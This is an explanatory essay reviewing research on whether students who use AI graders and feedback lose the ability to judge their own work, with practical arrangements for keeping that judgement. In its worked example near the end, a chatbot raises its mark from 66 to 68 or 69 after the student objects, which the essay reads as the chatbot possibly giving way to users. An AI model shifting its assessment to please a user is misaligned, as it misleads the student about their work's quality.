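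This counts against the idea that students lose their judgement, since a group losing it would be unlikely to find more and more faults. But the figures track the group as a whole rather than individual students, and people may have been tired of the course by December. Nobody checked whether the complaints were justified, so a student who complained about every comment would look more discerning in these figures than one who accepted the good ones.

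The study can't show whether judgement failed to develop, because every student used AI and there was no comparison group. The students were also judging a chatbot's comments, which is easier in one respect than judging an essay, because anyone can see when a comment is about a point they never made.

More worryingly, a program for detecting AI-written text classified 8.5% of the first essays as probably AI-generated, and 40.3% of the last. The program does not officially support Estonian, but it correctly sorted the 50 texts Karjus and colleagues tested it on, half written by humans and half fully generated. Some of the students' verdicts on the feedback may also have come from a chatbot. If most were their own, the group was getting more critical of AI comments while leaving more of the writing to AI, which is roughly what we would expect if students could judge quality but weren't using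 that ability.

### What students say about their own reliance

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026) report a survey that asked students whether AI had harmed them. In spring 2026, 118 students in 12 AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the US rated 60 statements on a scale from 1 to 4.

Manikonda and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reliance. Cognitive reliance means using AI to recall, organise, combine or evaluate information, or to solve problems. Early reliance means turning to AI before thinking alone, searching or asking an instructor. The psychology student who asks "What grade would this get?" before rereading the essay shows both, because the chatbot evaluates the essay before the student does.

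In this survey, students with more early reliance (consulting AI too soon) reported more academic benefit and also more harm. Cognitive reliance (using AI for demanding work) was associated with positive effects but had no reliable link with harm. However, the measure of harm is very broad. It averages seven statements that cover damaged critical thinking but also stress, lower motivation, unfair advantage and fear of using AI.

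Surprisingly, the link between early reliance and harm was strongest among students who scored high on evaluation literacy, the survey's measure of how carefully students assess what AI gives them. The link was moderate among average scorers and absent among low scorers. This doesn't show that the best judges have the most to lose, because the scale doesn't measure how well students judge. Six of its eight statements are about how important the student thinks it is to check AI output. The average score was 3.52 out of 4, so the "high" level, one standard deviation above that, is at the top of the scale. The most likely explanation is that students who care a lot about checking are the ones who notice, or admit, that they have skipped it.

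Students whose instructors discouraged AI reported fewer benefits, and less help in learning to use it well, than students whose instructors allowed it with limits, but they did not report significantly less harm. Clearer rules also did not reliably weaken the link between early reliance and harm.

All of this evidence is self-reported, collected at a single point in time from people who chose to answer. It can't distinguish students who lost the ability to judge quality from those who never developed it or don't use it. Self-reports are also especially unreliable for this ability, because students who judge their own work badly are likely to misjudge whether they have become worse at it.

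### Experiments on self-assessment

Two experiments measured how accurately students assess themselves. In *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) had 459 upper secondary pupils write an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them. The pupils rated their own performance, revised the essay and rated themselves again. A randomly chosen group revised with comments from GPT-3.5, and the others revised without feedback.

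On average, the comments made no significant difference to how accurately pupils assessed themselves. Pupils whose first self-assessment had been far off improved more with AI comments than similar pupils did without them, but pupils who had assessed themselves accurately at first became less accurate after getting the comments. This decline comes from an exploratory analysis, and chance probably explains some of it, because pupils who were exactly right the first time could not improve.

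If the decline is partly real, it comes closest to being evidence that AI feedback can damage judgement that was already good. But the pupils' situation was very different from the psychology student's. They got comments once, rather than over a term, and rated their own revised text with the comments fresh in mind. To find out whether their ability had changed, the researchers would have had to take the AI away and have the pupils judge work they had not seen before.

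*Beyond Access* (2026) compared students' self-assessments with their unaided performance. Undergraduates on a statistics course worked without an LLM, with unrestricted access to one, or with guidance on using it. The researchers subtracted each student's unaided score from the student's own estimate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. In the final measurement, the average gap was +7.7 points for students without AI, −8.3 for those with unrestricted access and +4.0 for the guided group.

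Students with a chatbot readily available underestimated their scores by about as much as students without one overestimated theirs. The guided group had the largest share of students whose estimates were within ten points of their scores. These differences are weakly supported, because the last was borderline statistically significant and the groups did not differ reliably on two of the three topics reported individually.

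Underconfidence is not what people usually fear from AI, but it makes sense if students who relied on a chatbot knew how much of the work it had done. It doesn't show that their judgement was poor in general, because they were estimating their own understanding of statistics and not the quality of a piece of work, which is what an essay writer needs to judge. A student can know that they understand eyewitness research and still not realise that their essay about it is a 2:2.

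### How people perform when the AI is gone

*Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (Zheldibayeva, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI in schools by Fesler and colleagues, which found only 20 high-quality studies among more than 800. In the studies that could test cause and effect, AI often improved pupils' performance, but the gains frequently shrank once pupils had to work without it. Tools that guided pupils through the reasoning step by step, instead of giving them the answer, tended to promote deeper learning.

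*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provides a well-known example from school mathematics. Manikonda and colleagues summarise the result as showing that unrestricted help can raise pupils' performance while the AI is available without a matching gain once they work alone, and that safeguards designed to support learning reduce the problem.

It isn't obvious how Bastani and colleagues' result applies to someone who asks for a grade. A pupil who gets the solution from a chatbot skips the maths. The psychology student has already done the equivalent work by reading the studies and writing 1,500 words, but skips judging the essay. The comparison therefore gives little reason to expect worse essays and a fair reason to expect weaker judgement. It is only an analogy, because the study tested maths.

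In a randomised experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025), students revised essays with an AI, with a human expert, with a checklist tool or with no help. According to the summary in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), the students with AI improved their essay scores most but had no advantage in learning or in applying what they learned to something new. They also did less metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking, including evaluating the work. Fan and colleagues called this pattern "metacognitive laziness".

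This shows only that using AI gave students no advantage, though people often cite it as evidence that AI harms learning. The result on evaluation supports the narrower claim that students judge less while an AI is helping them, which fits the idea that they leave their judgement unused. If that habit lasted for years, it could keep their judgement from developing, but a study of a single essay can't show whether the habit lasts.

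The best recent evidence on development comes from Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, an experiment with 1,176 first-year science students in 48 course sections at four universities. Over ten weeks, each student wrote and revised three scientific arguments. Ates randomly assigned whole sections to one of four kinds of feedback:

- comments from two classmates
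- comments from GPT-5, straight after the draft
- comments from GPT-5 after the student had assessed the draft against the rubric
- a combination of self-assessment, classmates' comments and GPT-5's comments, after which the student explained which suggestions they had accepted or rejected

In the last week, everyone wrote a new argument under supervision, without AI or the internet. Both the revisions and the final task were scored from 4 to 16.

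| Feedback | Average gain from draft to revision | Score on the later task without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates only | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| GPT-5 straight away | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-assessment, then GPT-5 | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-assessment, classmates and GPT-5 | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Students who received immediate comments from GPT-5 produced better revisions than those who received comments from classmates. On the later task, the students with classmates' comments did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Students who assessed their own drafts first scored 1.15 points (0.39 standard deviations) higher on the later task than those who went straight to GPT-5.

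Nothing here suggests that students lost any ability. The group that went straight to GPT-5 had averaged 10.5 on a similar task at the start, so it improved by about a point, though the topics differed. The gap between the groups fits the claim that an ability develops less when AI does the evaluating. All three AI groups got comments from GPT-5, so the comments alone can't explain why one group fell behind.

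Ates cautions that the self-assessment groups also spent more time on the task, which may explain some of their advantage. The comparison with classmates' feedback is also imperfect, because those students practised judging when they reviewed other people's drafts. The final task tested writing. Students who write better arguments may also judge arguments better, but Ates did not ask them to mark any.

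In Ates's exploratory analysis, going straight to GPT-5 harmed students with low feedback literacy the most. In Manikonda and colleagues' survey, by contrast, the link to harm was strongest among students who valued checking most. Ates's experiment deserves more weight because it measured what students could do, while the survey measured what they thought had happened to them.

### Confidence and deference in medicine

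Diagnosis is closer to marking than maths is, because both diagnosing and marking involve weighing evidence to reach a judgement. But unlike an essay's mark, which stays a matter of opinion, a diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong.

Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment by researchers at Queen Mary University of London and universities in the Netherlands, Brazil and Canada. Medical students worked through virtual patients using the Isabel Clinical Educator, a teaching tool. One group had only the cases, another also had lecturers' feedback, a third had AI support without feedback, and a fourth had AI support plus feedback from both the tool and the lecturers. The fourth group did best. The students with AI support but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident.

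If that result holds up, it is the clearest warning for a student who asks a chatbot about an essay alone the night before a deadline. But Stephenson and Armstrong give neither the number of students nor any scores, so the gap could be large or trivial. They also don't say whether the students still had the AI when they were tested, so we can't tell whether the skill failed to develop or the students just didn't use it. In the result's favour, Rakesh Patel, one of the researchers who led the study, helped to create the tool, according to Isabel Healthcare's *Isabel Clinical Educator*, so he was unlikely to go looking for a bad result.

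Another experiment had a more hopeful result. In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) varied whether 336 medical students could use AI while training to diagnose lung cancer, while practising, or both. They found that using AI during training and earlier practice can improve the diagnoses students later make on their own. People can evidently learn to judge from an AI's judgements, at least when there is a correct answer.

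Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. When the explanations were misleading, students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that students early in medical school gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not seem to distinguish the AI's helpful influence from its harmful influence.

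These were beginners, so some may have lacked the ability to judge rather than failed to use it. According to Xu, quoted in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI's explanation against it, whereas a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion in the first place.

The same article reports that the people who deferred most to the AI were the worst at the task without it. So if a survey found that the students who most often ask chatbots for grades are the worst judges of essays, their weak judgement may have led them to use chatbots, rather than chatbot use weakening their judgement. Only an experiment, or repeated tests of the same people, could distinguish between these explanations.

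People who know their own level may not act on that knowledge. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) analysed a tutorial that helped people assess their own performance on logical reasoning problems. Among those who had initially misjudged themselves, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But when the AI gave misleading advice, the tutorial made almost no difference to how often people reached the right answer. A student could learn to predict their marks well and still give way when a chatbot wrongly disagrees.

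The evidence on confidence is mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which scores rose by about 3 points with AI help, but people overestimated their performance by about 4. The statistics students with unrestricted AI underestimated themselves. Both results can be right, because people in the first experiment rated work they had done with AI, while the statistics students' estimates were compared with what they could do without it. A student may therefore overrate a draft that a chatbot has approved and underrate what they could write alone.

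Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. Alsaiari and colleagues point out that testing accuracy would require comparing students' self-assessments with an independent assessment of the work.

### What compressed marks could do to a student's picture of their level

AI graders pull marks towards the middle, which could distort how students see themselves even if it doesn't weaken their ability to judge quality. Nobody seems to have tested this on students, so it is an inference from the size of the graders' errors.

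On a single essay, this narrower range of marks flatters a weak writer and discourages a strong one. Over several essays, it also makes progress hard to see. Corsi and colleagues found that models gave marks 2.5 to 3 points apart to work that lecturers had marked 10 points apart. If the same ratio applies to one student's essays over time, and the psychology student improves by a whole degree class in a year, from 55 to 65, the chatbot's marks would rise by about 3 points.

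Chance alone could produce a change of that size, since the repeat marks that Kay and colleagues collected suggest that ChatGPT's marks for the same essay often differ by 2 or 3 points between chats. The student could reasonably conclude that a year's work had achieved nothing, and someone whose essays had become 10 points worse could reasonably conclude that they had not declined.

Students might come to share the AI's view, and an experiment on a different task suggests that people absorb something from an AI's caution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people sorted images into two categories and gave a probability for each judgement. At first they learned the correct answer after every image, and then they saw an AI's predictions. One group saw the probabilities of an overly conservative AI, whose estimates stay too close to the middle. Another saw the same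 AI's probabilities after the researchers had corrected them, and the rest saw only the category it chose. Finally, everyone judged images with no feedback.

People's own probability estimates became more accurate after they saw the badly calibrated AI's. This may be because people tend to be too sure of themselves, so an underconfident AI moves their estimates in the right direction. By analogy, compressed marks might help a student who swings between thinking an essay is brilliant and thinking it is hopeless, but mislead one who already judges well. Liebenow and colleagues' pupils showed a similar split, though they received comments rather than marks.

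The analogy is imperfect because the people judging images had started by learning the right answers, whereas a student usually gets a lecturer's mark only a few times a term. Because students have so few marks to check the chatbot against, it could influence them more strongly, or they could learn to ignore it.

Any test of this would have to measure weak and strong students separately, because their errors would be in opposite directions and could cancel out in the average.

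### The experiment that is missing

Published results on whether relying on AI feedback weakens students' ability to judge quality are hard to find. A direct test would have the same students judge work unaided before and after a period in which a chatbot grades their work, and compare them with a control group. Yan's *Foster or Hinder Learning?* describes a project on a related question, whether generative AI helps or hinders learning when students assess themselves.

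A study could test over one term whether relying on AI feedback weakens students' ability to judge quality. At the start, psychology students would each mark a dozen of the previous year's essays, give reasons, and predict the mark for an essay of their own. Several lecturers would have marked every essay independently, because one lecturer's mark is too unreliable to serve as the right answer. Researchers would then randomly assign the students to three groups. The first would get a chatbot's mark and comments on every draft before forming a view. The second would judge their drafts without AI. The third would judge first and then see the chatbot's mark and comments, since students who practise without any comparison may not improve. At the end of term, everyone would mark a dozen new essays without help.

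If the group that had delegated its grading marked less accurately than at the start, while the others did not, its members would have lost some ability. If every group improved but that group improved least, its members would have developed less ability than they could have. To detect ability that students had but weren't using, the researchers would need one more round, in which students marked essays with a chatbot's mark beside each one, some of those marks deliberately wrong by ten points. Unused ability would show up in students who had marked accurately alone but followed the wrong marks.

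By a standard rule of thumb, the number of students an experiment needs in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the expected effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as the 0.39 that Ates found between the self-assessment group and the group that went straight to GPT-5 would take about 105 students per group, which is manageable. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 400 per group, more than most psychology departments could recruit from one year's students.

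The harder problem is keeping the control group from using AI. Most UK undergraduates already use it for assessed work, and in one Estonian course that encouraged students to write unaided, two essays in five looked machine-written by the end. Researchers can hold the tests in a supervised room without internet, as Ates did, but they can't supervise a term of drafts written at home. Some students in the control group would ask a chatbot for a grade anyway, which alone would shrink the difference between the groups.

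## How can a student use an AI grader and keep judging for themselves?

The psychology student has an essay due tomorrow and can't wait for that experiment, but can change what they ask the chatbot. Asking "What grade would this get?" leaves the judging to the chatbot. Each arrangement in the table gives some of it back to the student, and most of them are easy to combine.

| Arrangement | What the student does | What the student still judges |
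|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Marks the essay against the criteria before opening the chatbot | How good the essay is |
| Supply the standard | Finds the course's criteria and one or two marked essays, reads them and pastes them in | What the course counts as good |
| Ask for evidence and no grade | Reads the passages the chatbot quotes under each criterion | Whether those passages meet the criterion |
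| Ask for questions | Answers questions about weak spots instead of copying corrections | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Accept or reject | Gives a reason for following or ignoring each comment | Which comments are right and worth the time |
| Check with a person | Shows a few verdicts to a tutor or classmate | How far to trust the chatbot |

### Choosing which comments to act on

The largest test of any of these arrangements is about choosing between comments. Alsaiari and colleagues studied RiPPLE, an online platform where students write study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, worked examples and flashcards. In each of four rounds, a student wrote one item, rated three by classmates and practised on ten more. Students could get help from an LLM while drafting. They then assessed their own work, said how confident they were and submitted it. Classmates rated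 it against a rubric.

Successive cohorts got the LLM's help in different forms. In the comments-only version, students could request a list of strengths and suggestions and use it as they chose. In the optional-chat version, they could open a chat with the LLM at any point but got no comments unless they asked. In the select-and-discuss version, they got comments, picked the suggestions they thought worth pursuing and discussed those with the LLM.

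| | Comments only | Optional chat | Select and discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| Students | 3,723 | 3,951 | 5,363 |
| Items written | 14,425 | 15,548 | 21,323 |
| Model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
| Items edited after AI help (estimate) | 14.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| Edits per item (estimate) | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in own assessment, 1 to 5 | 4.13 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
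| Classmates' rating, 0 to 5 | 4.19 | 4.24 | 4.33 |

Students opened the optional chat for only about 1% of items, and edited just 32 of the 15,548 items after asking for help. Students who got comments without further prompting went straight from them to the self-assessment 79% of the time. In the select-and-discuss version, students picked at least one suggestion for 63% of items.

The gap in editing is probably real but smaller than it looks. In the comments-only version, the researchers counted only edits made straight after the comments, but in select-and-discuss they counted any later edit.

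The effect on quality is much less certain. The optional-chat students rarely saw an AI comment, yet classmates rated their work slightly higher than the comments-only students' work. The cohorts may therefore have differed by about 0.05 points for reasons unrelated to AI. The select-and-discuss students scored only 0.08 points higher than the optional-chat students, and they also had a newer model.

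Picking a suggestion takes only a small judgement about quality, and students did not have to write down their reasons. They assessed their own work only after the AI had helped, so the study can't show what happens when students judge first. The researchers also did not test whether students were better at judging work later, without the AI.

An ordinary chat window won't prompt the psychology student to choose which suggestions to accept, so the student has to ask for that step, for example: "Give me a numbered list of suggestions, don't rewrite anything, and wait for me to say which ones I accept and why."

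Students have to do more when they must give reasons for their decisions. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) describes an introductory computing course in which students explained why they had rejected or changed the AI's suggestions. Markers saw critical engagement in 81% of the first essays and 77% of the second. They had not rated this in earlier years, so it is unclear how much the explaining contributed, and using AI did not independently predict essay scores. The Estonian students studied by Karjus and colleagues also wrote a verdict on the AI's comments every week, but a growing share of their essays looked machine-written. Giving a reason for each decision protects students' judgement of the AI's comments, but not necessarily their judgement of anything else.

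A student can look for grounds to reject a comment by asking the chatbot what it assumed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways of making people stop and think while they wrote with AI. Participants described a "what if" exercise as more helpful, but examining the AI's assumptions did more to reduce over-reliance, without adding mental load. If the chatbot replies that it assumed the marker wants research from the last ten years, the psychology student can check the department's criteria for that requirement. The reply may not give the real reason for the comment, but the student can still check the assumption.

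### Judging before the chatbot does

Committing to a judgement first is a cognitive forcing function, a step meant to keep people from automatically accepting the AI's answer. According to the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews, this works more reliably in one-off decisions than explaining the AI's recommendation does. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These may also be the people who would skip the step if it were optional.

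The most direct evidence from students is Ates's experiment. Students who assessed their drafts before seeing GPT-5's comments later wrote better arguments without AI, but they had also spent longer on the task.

In *Flipped Feedback*, Francis, Coates and colleagues (2026) tried a similar sequence without AI on a second-year biochemistry module at Swansea University. Students handed in a draft lab report, and only then got a list of common errors and a breakdown of the marks. They rated their draft from 1 to 5 on each criterion, predicted its mark and had a week to improve it. When they handed in the final version, they asked for detailed comments on two or three things of their choice.

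Among the 51 students who completed everything, average marks rose from 67.3 to 76.8 on one report and from 61.0 to 66.9 on the other. Students also had an extra week and the mark breakdown, so the self-assessment may explain only part of the rise.

The marks also don't show how accurate the students' predictions were. A student who predicted a mark above the marker's, but within 5% of it, got the predicted mark, so students had an incentive to guess slightly high. Some students found predicting hard, and one didn't know what standard of work corresponded to what grade. Marked examples could help with that problem.

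A student who judges their own work first need not then change that judgement to match the chatbot's. In an experiment by Liebenow and colleagues, pupils who had assessed themselves accurately became less accurate after getting AI comments, although chance may explain part of the drop.

### The course's standard, without a grade

Giving the AI the criteria and marked examples may not make its marks much more accurate, but the student has to find and read them first, and the student and the AI then refer to the same standard.

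Zheldibayeva and colleagues observed something close to this in a May 2026 case study of CyberScholar, a writing platform that gives AI feedback based on the teacher's own rubric, teaching materials and example work. The study covered 143 pupils in grades 7 to 11 (roughly ages 12 to 17) at five US schools. Pupils drafted an assignment, requested feedback under each criterion, revised and could ask again. Three of the schools used a version that also let pupils question the feedback.

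Pupils liked seeing the teacher's criteria applied to their own sentences. The researchers were surprised by how selectively pupils accepted, rejected or questioned suggestions, but they saw this only where teachers had presented the feedback as advice rather than a ruling.

The ratings drew more mixed reactions. CyberScholar gave up to four stars for each criterion, and some pupils found earning another star motivating. At one school, pupils submitted the same paper twice, unchanged, and got different ratings. "The ratings were kinda random," one said. A teacher at another school thought pupils were "too distracted by the stars" to read the comments properly, and worried that a strong pupil with three stars out of four would feel satisfied and not read on. Zheldibayeva and colleagues recommend making the scores less prominent and the explanations more so.

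This study looked at what people thought of the tool and didn't measure whether pupils' writing improved. Only 79 pupils completed the final survey. One teacher also complained that the AI sometimes suggested specific topics to investigate, which pupils should choose themselves. A rubric doesn't prevent the AI from making such suggestions.

Research on human marking also gives some support for leaving the grade out. Francis and colleagues cite a study by Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner in which temporarily withholding marks improved students' later performance, but also one by Mires and colleagues in which the delay made students anxious. Asking for a mark on each criterion instead of an overall grade doesn't help, because Kay and colleagues found AI marks less reliable for single criteria than for the work as a whole.

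An AI grader's feedback is more useful when it quotes passages from the essay, because the student can check it quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Those experiments did not involve students' essays, so applying them here is an argument by analogy. Checking a comment such as "Your critical evaluation is generally sound" takes as long as marking the essay. If the chatbot instead quotes a sentence and says it overstates what one study found, the student can find the sentence and look up the study.

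### Questions in place of corrections

A chatbot that asks "Which of these studies tested real witnesses?" leaves the student to find and fix the fault. It is uncertain whether people learn more this way, because two recent experiments had conflicting results.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared LLM tutoring by questions with explaining the right answer. After an error, the tutor asked people to try again, broke the problem into smaller questions and gave personal feedback as they worked. People tutored this way did 0.24 standard deviations better on similar new problems than those given the explanation, but took nearly twice as long. The experiment can't show which part of the tutoring helped, or whether it needed an LLM, since a teacher could write such questions in advance for common errors.

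Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, randomly assigned 199 US college students to two kinds of AI feedback while they learned a principle of teaching with words and pictures. One group got encouragement and hints, and saw the answer only if they kept struggling. The other got direct feedback immediately. Students given hints found the feedback more supportive and more mentally demanding, but they learned significantly less. Encouragement seems to have helped, but this gain disappeared because these students more often submitted three or more attempts at a task, which was associated with poorer learning. Some may have been guessing.

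The types of help differed, which may explain the results. Smaller questions give a struggling person something they can do next, while a hint may leave them stuck. *Turning Errors into Successes* also predicts that questions will fail when someone knows too little to answer even the small ones. So the psychology student could ask for questions first, then for an explanation of any they still can't answer after rereading the paragraph. Both experiments used tasks with right answers, which leave more room for guessing than an essay does.

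Students can also have the AI quiz them on the subject, and Wonkhe found that some do when they expect to have to explain themselves later. A biomedical science student in its focus groups said they used AI "completely differently" when a module ended in an exam. The student would have it explain things, argue with it and then "get it to quiz me until I can actually do it myself." When a module had only coursework, the student just wanted help finishing it.

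Dickinson and Marshall (2026) begin with two students from one focus group. A maths student with an exam ahead worked through her assignment properly, while a computing student with only coursework used AI on "autopilot". They treat the exam as the only difference, but the students also took different subjects, and either could have behaved the same way with the other's assessment. The biomedical student is better evidence because the same person's habits changed with the assessment.

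All of this comes from what student representatives said in focus groups, and nobody compared their accounts with their chat histories. Still, the psychology student could easily try the idea by arranging to explain the essay to a friend without notes before handing it in. This wouldn't suit everyone, since a mature student told Wonkhe that an interview-style assessment had distressed many of those who took it.

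### Checking a few verdicts with a person

A student can't learn from the other arrangements whether the chatbot's standard matches the department's. Someone who knows the department has to look at some of the same work. In the trial by Lu and colleagues, teaching assistants checked every AI suggestion, but a student working alone can realistically ask about only one or two. How many checks are enough is an open question.

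An AI grader can also confirm a person's criticism. In the CyberScholar study, a teacher told a pupil that the jumps between his paragraphs were abrupt, and the pupil disagreed. When the AI gave the same feedback, he decided the problem must be real and worked on it. Agreement between a teacher and an AI is better confirmation than agreement between two chatbots, because chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

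Classmates are easier to reach than lecturers and notice different things from an AI. In *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), students valued the AI for sticking to the rubric and their peers for understanding a draft's tone, flow and intention, though they didn't always find peers reliable either. CRADLE suggests using AI to work out what to ask a person. It's hard to ask a busy lecturer "Is my essay any good?", but "Does this paragraph count as critical evaluation, or am I still describing?" takes a minute to answer.

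The verdicts most worth checking are those where the student and the chatbot disagree. The student should also check one or two where they agree, because both may have missed the same thing.

### The eyewitness essay, asked both ways

On Thursday evening the student pastes in the essay, types "What grade would this get?" and gets a mark of 66, praise for the structure and four suggestions. The student had hoped for a First and writes back, "Really? I thought the critical evaluation was quite strong." The chatbot agrees that it is a strength and says the essay could get 68 or 69.

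The student learns almost nothing about the essay from this disagreement. They had not formed a view before they saw the 66, so "quite strong" mostly expresses disappointment and doesn't refer to any particular paragraph. The higher mark may mean that the first was too low, or only that the chatbot gives way when users object. The advice to criticise the studies is still on the list, but the student now has a reason to ignore it.

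Suppose the student starts with the department's criteria instead. Before opening the chatbot, they write down a mark and a reason for each of the four criteria, and the marks average 62. They keep these notes out of the chat so that the chatbot can't echo them. Then they paste in the essay question, the criteria, two of last year's marked essays and their own essay. They write: "Don't give a grade. For each criterion, quote the passage that matters most, say what it shows, and ask me a question if you see a problem."

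| Criterion | Student's own view | Chatbot's reply | What the student does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the research | 66: covers the main studies | Quotes the account of how a weapon draws a witness's attention, and sees no problem | Looks at the module outline, finds two lectures on police line-ups and adds a paragraph |
| Use of evidence | 62: every claim has a reference | Quotes "witnesses are usually wrong", which cites one laboratory study, and asks if that supports "usually" | Accepts, and checks the other claims for the same fault |
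| Critical evaluation | 56: the section on memory only describes studies | Quotes that section and asks which of the studies tested real witnesses | Accepts, and rewrites the section around that difference |
| Structure | 64: the argument is easy to follow | Quotes the last paragraph and asks whether it is too short | Rejects, because the criteria ask for a conclusion that follows from the argument, and this one does |

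The student learns the most from the disagreement about evidence. They had been checking whether each claim had a reference, but the criterion is whether the reference supports the claim, and they can use that on the next essay. The disagreement about structure is unresolved, so it is a good one to show a classmate. The student and the AI agreed about knowledge, but both were wrong because neither judgement took account of what the lecturer taught.

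A real chatbot might do worse than this one, by misquoting the essay or asking something vague. The student would notice a misquotation when they looked for the passage. The exchange also takes far longer than asking for a grade. A student with only an hour could do it just for critical evaluation, the criterion they had marked lowest.

When the department returns the essay, the student can compare the marker's comments with their own four judgements. If they had only the chatbot's 66, they could check its guess but not their own judgement.

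### When a quick verdict is enough, and when no arrangement helps

Students don't need to do any of this for questions such as whether a word is misspelt or a reference list follows the required format, because anyone can look up the answer and it doesn't change with the marker. Checking a correction also takes less effort than finding the mistake. The student can paste in the reference list and fix what the chatbot finds, as long as they check authors, dates and page numbers against the original articles, since a chatbot can invent missing details.

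This is different for students still learning to write in English, because spelling and grammar may be the skills their course teaches. Scherer and colleagues found that the gains in grammar and spelling from automated feedback had almost vanished by later tests. A student whose draft is fixed by a quick correction may make the same mistake the next week.

None of these arrangements, however, makes a chatbot's prediction of a degree class reliable. Judging the work first gives the student a second opinion, but it doesn't make the chatbot's mark more certain. If both estimates are a 2:1, the student may have made the same error as the chatbot.

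Much of the uncertainty comes from human markers, so a better chatbot could remove only part of it. With the correlations from Laming's better year and a standard deviation of 10, as before, an essay with a true score of exactly 66 would get a 2:1 from a lecturer only between half and two thirds of the time.

A student who needs a rough idea of their degree class, perhaps because a master's course requires a 2:1, will probably get a better estimate by averaging the marks their department has already given them than by using an AI grader. Those marks come from the people whose standard counts, and averaging several essays cancels out some of the harsh and generous marking.
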